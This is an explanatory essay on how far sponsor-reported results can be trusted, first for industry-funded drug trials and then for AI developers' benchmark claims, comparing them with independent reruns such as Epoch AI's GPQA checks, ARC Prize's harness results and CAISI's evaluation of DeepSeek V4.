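The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that standard assessments cannot explain. They thought a sponsor might influence a study in ways ranging from how the question is framed, through the design and analysis, to "spin" in the conclusions. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, objected in a Medical Xpress article (2017) that no standard tool counts industry sponsorship as a risk of bias.

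Spin is the easiest of these for a reader to catch, because the results and the conclusion are in the same paper. The ratio of 0.83 means that conclusions in industry-sponsored papers matched the results about a sixth less often than conclusions in other papers did, though only six papers measured this. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in animal studies without industry money, but 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored papers reached a conclusion in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of the other 28. With so few papers, the difference in conclusions could be due to chance.

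The Cochrane team rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The interval for harms is so wide that industry studies could have been much more or much less favourable.

### Do companies just test better drugs?

Some of Cochrane's gap, like the gap in Goldman's cancer-drug figures, could come from companies choosing more promising drugs to test rather than from bias. Which explanation is right matters a great deal to the reader.

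Suppose that independent trials favour 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, and that half the drugs they test work. Half of these trials will be favourable, and a favourable one should leave a reader 80% confident in the drug. Industry trials, at 1.27 times that rate, are favourable 63.5% of the time. There are two simple ways this could happen:

- Companies test the same mix of drugs, but manage to turn 27% of their unfavourable results into favourable ones. A favourable industry trial should then leave the reader only 67% confident.
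- Companies run honest trials of better drugs, 72.5% of which work. A favourable industry trial should then leave the reader 91% confident, which is more than an independent trial would.

So the same risk ratio could justify marking industry trials down or marking them up.

Different funders often test the same pair of drugs against each other, so Oostrom could hold the drugs constant and compare results by funder. Wyeth, for example, introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for trials comparing it with Prozac, made by its rival Eli Lilly. In double-blind randomised trials of the two drugs, Effexor did better in twelve of the fourteen that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding.

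Oostrom then did this systematically for 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. The same drug, compared with the same alternatives, appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial, and was 43% more likely to show a statistically significant advantage. Better drugs can't explain this, because the drugs were the same. But she also found that companies tend to test more effective drugs and compare them with weaker ones. A simple comparison of industry trials with other trials, like most of those Cochrane pooled, can't separate these choices from the effect of sponsorship on the same drug's results.

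The sponsorship effect hardly changed when Oostrom adjusted for visible differences in dose, trial length, number of patients and patients' characteristics. Selective publication seems to explain much more of it. A trial was more likely to be published if a sponsored drug did well in it, and this link was much weaker for unsponsored drugs. Her data included results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials preregistered between 2006 and 2010. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones she could find, including them would remove between half and nine-tenths of the effect.

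Oostrom acknowledges that the last estimate is rough, since it depends on assumptions about trials nobody can see. The sponsorship effect was also unclear for antipsychotics taken alone, and psychiatric drugs may not be typical. But the comparison of identical drugs is still good evidence that the sponsor affects what gets published, and that a careful reader of the individual papers wouldn't notice the effect.

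Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials. Each study compared commercially funded trials with other trials in the same meta-analysis, which address much the same question. The combined results showed no clear difference. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), where a figure below 1 means that commercially funded trials exaggerated the benefit.

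Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned to split the studies into two groups. The studies that looked only at whether a company had paid found no exaggeration (ratio 1.06, interval 0.95 to 1.17). The studies that looked at whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial found that trials with such funders exaggerated benefits by 12% on average (interval 3% to 21%). They say that this needs confirmation, partly because it differs from earlier findings.

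Comparing trials within a meta-analysis removes much of the effect of choosing a promising drug or a weak competitor, which is probably one reason the difference is smaller than Cochrane's. If the split holds up, a company's control over a trial matters more than its money. Readers then have little reason to discount the result of a trial that a company paid for if others designed it, analysed it and decided whether to publish it. They can't tell from the funder's name alone who made those decisions.

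### The doctors who marked down industry trials

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested how much weight doctors give a sponsor when they read about a new drug. They approached 503 American internists, and 269 (53%) took part. Each participant read three abstracts about invented drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina.

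Each abstract described a trial of one of three drugs, with high, medium or low rigour. It either said nothing about funding, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government funder, or named a large drug company in which the lead author had a financial interest. This made 27 versions. Every doctor saw each level of rigour once and each kind of funding statement once, in random combinations.

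The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones and were readier to prescribe on the basis of the strong ones. They also marked down the industry trials, whatever the rigour. Compared with an abstract that didn't mention funding, industry funding gave these odds ratios:

- 0.63 for seeing the trial as highly rigorous (95% interval 0.46 to 0.87)
- 0.71 for having confidence in the results (0.51 to 0.98)
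- 0.68 for being willing to prescribe the drug (0.49 to 0.94)

Compared with NIH funding, the odds ratio for willingness to prescribe was 0.52.

MDedge, a medical news site, misread the odds ratio of 0.68 as meaning that doctors were 32% less likely to prescribe. If half the doctors would prescribe a drug when no funding was stated, an odds ratio of 0.68 lowers that share to about 40%, a fall of a fifth. In the comparison with the NIH, 50% would become 34%. The effect was still substantial, since the same report put the drop from medium to low rigour at 36%. Learning that a company had funded the trial therefore lowered willingness to prescribe almost as much as learning that the trial was poorly designed.

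Kesselheim and colleagues found this worrying, especially because the discount was about as large for rigorous trials as for weak ones. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) quotes their view that a trial's rigour should be a primary determinant of its credibility. They also thought suspicion of the funder was less appropriate when a trial was randomised, double-blind and well controlled. Industry had paid for many important trials, and too much scepticism could keep good treatments from patients. They gave the example of a large, well-designed trial whose results many readers of a leading journal declined to act on, with industry funding as a key reason.

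Jeffrey Drazen, editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the experiment, agreed with them. In his editorial "Believe the data", he wrote that decisions about practice should depend on "the quality of the information conveyed in the full study report". This is close to Yudkowsky's argument, with the study report in place of the technical case.

*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a reply on the journal's blog, agreed that the full report is the main thing to consider, but added that even an eight-page article can't capture every decision behind a trial. Even if the trial is large, randomised and blinded, the company may have left negative studies unpublished, swapped the main outcome for one that looked better, or compared its drug with a weak alternative. The reply argued that doctors had learned this from drugs such as rofecoxib, a painkiller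 sold as Vioxx, and were right to remember it.

Two other commentators mostly sided with the doctors but were less sure about the size of the discount. David Gorski, a surgeon who writes for Science-Based Medicine, thought the doctors had it about right or were perhaps a little too sceptical. He also wondered whether they trusted the NIH too much. *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, argued that a discount is rational if hidden problems are more common in industry trials, but that a few notorious cases can't show that they are, or by how much. The post also noted that three of the experiment's nine authors had taken money from drug companies or their trade association, though the blogger didn't think this made the study less credible.

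### Who was right about the discount?

Cochrane's results count against Drazen. If a study's visible rigour made its funder irrelevant, industry trials with equal or better methods should not produce favourable results more often than other trials, unless the drugs were better. Oostrom's comparison of identical drugs makes it unlikely that better drugs fully explain the difference. Her work also suggests that much of the problem lies in unpublished trials, which readers cannot discover by studying the full report of a published one.

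The doctors' equal treatment of strong and weak trials is also easier to defend than it looks. In the earlier example, a company that ran four trials and published a favourable one reduced the likelihood ratio of a strong trial from 16 to 5.4, a factor of about three. For a weak trial that favours 60% of drugs that work and 40% of those that don't, the same behaviour reduces the ratio from 1.5 to 1.1, a factor of only 1.3, because the trial was weak evidence to begin with. If the main worry is hidden trials, rigorous studies should get the larger discount. Kesselheim and colleagues would be right if the main worry were bias in how the trial was conducted, since randomisation and blinding protect against that.

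None of this shows that the doctors' discount was the right size. The odds ratios describe how a group's ratings shifted and can't be converted into how much each doctor's belief changed. The disclosure also combined company funding with the lead author's financial interest, so some doctors may have been reacting mainly to the author's interest. Cochrane's 1.27 doesn't give the right size either, because part of it comes from the choice of drugs and competitors.

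It is also unclear how many doctors discount industry trials at all. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports a later experiment in which Dutch psychiatrists read about a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic. Being told that industry had funded the trial made no difference to how credible they found it, though they were more critical when the outcome was positive. Psychiatrists who received drug company funding or visits from drug representatives found the trial more credible. Another randomised trial, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners' confidence. Doctors who ignore the funder altogether are probably making a worse mistake than the internists did.

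A reader with time to look further can check some of the reasons for discounting a company's findings. If a trial registry shows that the company ran one trial of the drug and reported its planned outcome, the worry about hidden results mostly disappears. The reader can then check in the paper whether the competing drug was a fair choice and given at a proper dose. If the registry lists four trials and only one has been published, the company's involvement should lower the reader's trust more than it did before, however good that one trial is.

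## How do AI developers' results compare with outside tests?

Outsiders can usually repeat a test of an AI model with only the questions, access to the model and money for computing time, whereas a drug trial takes years and many patients to repeat. A developer that inflates its scores therefore runs a real risk that somebody will notice. Epoch AI ran one well-known test on eight developers' models and got scores that hardly differed from the published ones.

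### Eight developers on one test

The test was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from another organisation that tests AI models, gives human scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. From each developer, Epoch took the best model that it had also tested itself. All the models came out between 2023 and 2025.

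| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
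| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error, which measures how far its own score could be off by chance. Every ratio was between -1 and 1, so none of the differences was statistically significant, which would have required a ratio beyond about 2 in either direction.

The published scores averaged 0.7 points higher than Epoch's. Pooling Epoch's standard errors gives a rough 95% interval of −1.2 to 2.5 points, so the developers may have slightly overstated or slightly understated their models' performance. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed. Without that result, the average difference is 1.1 points, with an interval of −0.9 to 3.1.

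This makes it very unlikely that leading developers routinely added five or ten points to their GPQA scores. They could still have added a point or two, and a single developer could have added more without Epoch noticing. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, the difference would have been significant only if a developer had overstated its score by roughly 4 to 6 points. Most of that error seems to come from which 198 questions happen to be in the set. Both sides used the same questions, so comparing their results question by question could have revealed smaller gaps.

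A rerun also can't show whether a model saw the questions during training, because a model that had memorised the answers would score as well when Epoch ran the test as when its developer did.

Epoch AI checked only one model per developer, and results can differ for other models. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch ran that model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Either different test settings or exaggeration could explain a gap of that size. GPQA is now too easy to reveal much exaggeration in the newest models' scores. Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, so a claimed score could be at most 3.7 points higher.

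GPQA Diamond is also one of the simpler tests to run consistently. Epoch AI varied the instructions and settings for an open OpenAI model and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software, depend more on the setup. The choice of scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions) changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%.

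Outside testers also make mistakes, so when their score is well below the developer's, theirs may be the wrong one. For example, when Epoch ran open models through commercial hosting services, some services returned empty or cut-off answers, which counted as failures.

Evidence from other tests is limited. In *Close, But How Close?*, a project for a research fellowship called SPAR, Donahue compared developers' scores with independent ones across several benchmarks. SPAR's summary says the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, a larger difference than any in Epoch's table. But in SPAR's *How We Built This*, Donahue describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with that average. He also reports 27 problems with his method, and only 15 benchmarks had enough matched scores to use. The 5.0 figure is a good reason to check other benchmarks properly, but it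 is too unreliable to use as an estimate.

### Choosing which tests to report

A developer can report every score correctly and still give readers the wrong idea of its model, for instance through its choice of tests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games; and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI acknowledges that these are about as high as the tests can measure. The scores are impressive, but they can't show how far Astra is ahead of another model that also gets nearly everything right, or what it still gets wrong.

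Test scores can mislead readers even when they are reported accurately. In 2026, some commentators argued that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because the two scored about the same on a range of tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes the similar scores partly to tests on which the models were already close to the maximum, and partly to Mythos Preview results that came from an early version, weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Harder tests published later showed that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software weaknesses.

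### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Developers also choose the settings for a test, including the instructions given to the model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, with many plausible instructions. Most published scores were above the median of the results. This can happen without intent to deceive if a developer tries several instructions and reports the one that worked best.

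Developers' comparisons with rival models have a similar weakness. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) used AI models to analyse a random sample of 40 technical reports on language models. The developers had rerun the competing models under a single set-up for only eight of the reports.

Settings made an enormous difference when ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested GPT-6 Astra. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize connected Astra to them through two harnesses (another word for scaffolds). On the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness used OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6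 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six. Picking the best score matters a lot on the standard harness but hardly at all with OpenAI's context management, where all six scores are within about three points of each other. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site The Next Web, pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on OpenAI's set-up than at maximum effort on the standard harness.

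OpenAI had already defended its settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning, and the company argued that tests should match real use. On the public games, its settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize argues that its standard harness allows a fair comparison because it is minimal and shared by all developers, and that a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

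Both arguments are reasonable, because people use the scores for different purposes. A company deciding whether to build a product on Astra should care more about the 99.9%. Anyone comparing Astra with a model that ARC Prize tested on the standard harness needs the 62.7%. Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. This made the gain appear to be 92 points, when it was 55 on the standard harness.

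OpenAI had a stake in the higher number, but an outsider measured both. OpenAI also quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt on its launch page, who called Astra the best model they had ever tested and said it beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. Kamradt doesn't mention in the quotation that the 96% came from the harness with OpenAI's context management. Readers who trusted these figures because an independent body produced them still needed to know which harness it used.

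### Llama 4 on LMArena

A developer can also submit a different version of a model for testing from the one it releases. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website that rates models by having people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In an April 2025 statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

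Meta had used the entry's rating of 1417 to advertise Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. Its announcement, also quoted by Willison, attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, and The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, noted that Meta's entry tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Neowin reported that the unmodified model ranked below months-old rivals when LMArena tested it. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post ranking it 32nd.

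Meta had correctly reported the rating of 1417 and used the word "experimental". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges, despite its title, that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions. But many readers of the announcement would have assumed that the model they could download had earned that rating.

Meta's GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick, which is also in Epoch's table, was 2.8 points higher than Epoch's. This was the largest excess of the eight, but still small enough to be due to chance. Checking only that score would have revealed nothing wrong with Meta's reporting.

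*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena had allowed a few developers to test many versions privately and choose which scores to publish. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Choosing the best of so many inflates the rating. If all 27 were equally good and their ratings differed only by random error, the highest would on average be about two standard errors above the true value.

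Several of these researchers work for Cohere, a competing developer with its own models on LMArena, and they disclose this in the paper. Their conclusion that the site favoured a few big companies suits Cohere, so it deserves some of the same caution as Meta's announcement. LMArena confirmed in its statement that Meta's entry was a customised model, but not how many versions Meta tried.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

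OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its model o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch had put other leading models below 2%. The public didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test until OpenAI's announcement.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the test, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch was still finalising those 50, and OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and got it shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know OpenAI was involved, although Epoch says its contract would have let it tell them that an AI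 company was the sponsor.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or misreported its score. Replying to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI hadn't seen. Readers learned from the disclosure that trusting the score meant relying on an unwritten promise from OpenAI, which benefited from the score.

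The case also affects Epoch's standing as an outside check, since Epoch took money from OpenAI, one of the eight developers in its GPQA comparison. There is no obvious sign that the money helped OpenAI in that comparison. OpenAI's published score for GPT-5 was 1.2 points higher than Epoch's, and the published scores for Google's and Anthropic's models exceeded Epoch's by slightly more.

### What developers leave out

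Developers decide which subjects to report on. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from third parties. It scored their reporting from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation) on each of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who prepare data and moderate content.

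First-party reports averaged 0.77 for detail, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. This gap is probably exaggerated, because the researchers scored developers' reports even on subjects the reports ignored, but found third-party studies by searching for work on those subjects. A study of bias in language models, for example, is unlikely to score 0 on bias. The scores also don't measure whether an evaluation is correct.

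Only 8% of the developers' release reports covered data and moderation work. Reporting on environmental impact fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. Meta reported well on bias in its first two Llama models, but mentioned it only vaguely in the latest release the researchers studied.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. When discussing environmental impact, one said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Sensitive content got the most attention, which some interviewees attributed to companies' worries about their reputations.

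Readers can infer more from a developer's silence when the developer has the information. A developer knows roughly how much computing it used, so if it publishes nothing about energy, it has probably chosen not to. Reuel and colleagues found that reliable ways to measure privacy risks are scarce, so a developer that publishes nothing about privacy may have nothing to report.

Third parties can test a released model for bias or hate speech, but only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, what the moderators' working conditions were, or how much money and energy the training took. Readers who reject the developer's account will usually have no better source, so it makes more sense to demand more detail than to ignore what developers publish.

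### When a developer says its model is dangerous

An AI company's warning about its own model may be an awkward admission or an advertisement. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a large improvement in the ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, an initiative worth more than $100 million, so that they could secure important software.

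The warning may have hurt Anthropic's business. The company held back a product it could have sold more widely, paid for much of the security work, and gave regulators a reason to take an interest. But a model too powerful for general release also sounds impressive to customers and investors. In *Mythos or mirage*, an article for Airbus's security business, Jowers (2026) told security specialists to "look past the marketing". His employer sells security services, so he isn't neutral either.

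The strength of this evidence depends heavily on which reading is right. Suppose, using invented rates, that Anthropic would issue such a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real. If the danger weren't real, it might issue the warning only 5% of the time if doing so would lose it sales, giving a likelihood ratio of 16, but 50% of the time if doing so would attract customers, giving a ratio of 1.6. A reader who starts at even odds would end up 94% confident that the danger is real in the first case and 62% in the second. One who thinks the two readings equally likely should use the average false-warning rate, 27.5%, and would end up 74% confident. A reader unsure of the company's stake therefore can't give its warning the full weight of an adverse report.

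The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. AISI had run the same cyber tests since 2023, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, so it could compare the model with earlier ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. However, UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that other leading models did about as well on short tasks at AISI's "apprentice" level.

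Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network also had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

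AISI's results confirm the claim about weakly defended networks for anyone who trusts the institute, whatever Anthropic's reasons for making it. AISI doesn't sell the model, although a body set up to study AI risks may have some interest in finding them. The results don't reveal Anthropic's reasons, because a true claim can also be good advertising. They also show that GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview's original result.

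Epoch AI's review of the public evidence assessed claims about exploiting vulnerabilities separately from claims about finding them. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found the same bugs. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

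Epoch's review isn't fully independent of Anthropic, because some of its scores come from Anthropic's own tests and announcements, and others come from companies that Anthropic gave access to. Where those scores support Anthropic's claim, they don't independently confirm it.

Outside tests also can't establish how much capability is too much. Developers set their own danger thresholds in published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. When a company announces that its model has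 crossed such a threshold, an outside tester can check what the model did but has no agreed standard for judging whether that makes it too dangerous to release.

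## What happens when a developer and a government measure the same model?

On 24 April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimated that V4 trailed the most capable models of the day by about 3 to 6 months. A week later the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put the lag at about 8 months. Each estimate suited its publisher's interests, since DeepSeek wants customers and the US government wants American AI to stay ahead. But their scores were mostly close on the tests they both gave V4, and the main difference was which tests they counted.

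### DeepSeek's 3 to 6 months

DeepSeek's estimate refers to reasoning tests. On these, V4 at its strongest setting beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company doesn't show how it calculated the estimate, but release dates allow a rough check. When V4 was released, the two models it beat were about four and a half and five months old, and the two it trailed were about two months old. That puts V4 between two and four and a half months behind, so DeepSeek's estimate, if anything, slightly overstates the gap.

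It also tested V4 on 30 coding tasks collected from its own engineers. V4 solved 67% of them, one task fewer than Claude Opus 4.5 (70%), which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* called this self-assessment candid and unusual for a model launch. Admitting that V4 was a few months behind probably did DeepSeek little harm, even though the finding was unfavorable, because the model sold at a large discount. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, found it the cheapest of the larger frontier models, at $3.48 per million tokens of output (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes), against $30 for GPT-5.5. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *DeepSeek V4* gave its writers' impression that the gap "feels further" than DeepSeek admitted.

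### How CAISI got 8 months

CAISI used nine tests in five domains. It weighted the domains equally, and the tests within each domain equally, which gives the percentages in the second column.

| Test | Weight | V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 20% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 10% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | 10% | 44% | 60% | 78% |
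| FrontierScience (science) | 10% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 10% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 20% | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 6.7% | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 6.7% | 96% | 94% | 99% |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing. The method treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

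P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

In CAISI's method, a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit the results. It can then compare models that took different tests, since a low score on hard tasks can show as much ability as a high score on easy ones. Its chart of progress over time drew on 16 tests and 35 models.

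CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, with margins of error just under 30 points. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4 performed at roughly the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier.

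CAISI says it chose this version of the theory because it is simple and predicts results well. But this version sums up each model in a single number, which hides how much V4's performance varies between tasks. V4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on hacking puzzles, abstract reasoning and PortBench, which tests models on rewriting programs in another programming language. The 8-month figure averages over these strengths and weaknesses, and few users' work matches CAISI's mix of tests.

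### Where the gap comes from

CAISI first repeated DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond test to rule out mistakes in its own set-up. It got 90.4%, close to the 90.1% DeepSeek had published. Epoch AI found similarly close matches for other developers.

The two agreed less well on SWE-Bench Verified, where DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 and CAISI 74%. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffolding and token limits. That tendency can't fully explain V4's gap, because Opus 4.6 dropped much less, from 80.8% in DeepSeek's table to 79% in CAISI's. DeepSeek had tested V4 with its own in-house tools, which may have suited the model better.

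The choice of tests matters far more. A simple average using CAISI's weights gives V4 63% and Opus 4.6 71%. Without the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and with the remaining three domains weighted equally, the averages are 84% and 85%. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months before V4, so two-thirds of CAISI's own tests support a conclusion close to DeepSeek's. But those six tests can't settle the matter, because all three models scored above 90% in maths, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher.

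CAISI also described the disagreement as larger than it was. It read DeepSeek's data as showing that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would mean a lag of about 2 months. DeepSeek's main table supports this only loosely. V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on 8 of their 21 shared tests, and higher than GPT-5.4 on 6 of 17, with one tie. Many of the margins are small, so CAISI's reading is defensible, but DeepSeek had drawn a more modest conclusion from the same data, a lag of 3 to 6 months. Comparing CAISI's estimate of 8 months with 2 months instead of 3 to 6 makes DeepSeek look more boastful.

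A chart in CAISI's evaluation has a similar slant. One half shows tests that DeepSeek selected, and the other shows tests from CAISI's suite on which V4 lagged. The chart leaves out FrontierScience and the maths tests, on which V4 did well and which were also missing from DeepSeek's main table. A reader who saw only the chart could conclude that V4 did badly on every test DeepSeek hadn't chosen. CAISI published all nine scores, so anyone who reads the full table can correct that impression.

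### What a reader can check

Much of the evidence for CAISI's figure would be just as strong if a university had published it. Anyone with enough computing power can download V4 and rerun the public tests. The GPQA result shows that CAISI could set the model up properly. Two of the tests were held out, which makes it less likely that a model did well because it had seen the questions in training.

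*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern in a separate set of about 110 comparisons from 17 tests. The authors measured the time between a closed model (one available only through its developer) reaching a given score and the first open-weight model matching it. Open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The authors suspect that developers of open models train towards public tests or fail to filter the questions out of their training data.

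They also warn that private tests can make open models look worse than they are. Testers often run open models through hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running V4 on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. Another distortion is harder to avoid, because an outsider can test a closed model only by sending questions to its developer's service, and the developer might keep those questions. The authors think this kind of exposure could have inflated closed models' scores on the ARC-AGI tests, which would exaggerate the lag, but they don't show that it did.

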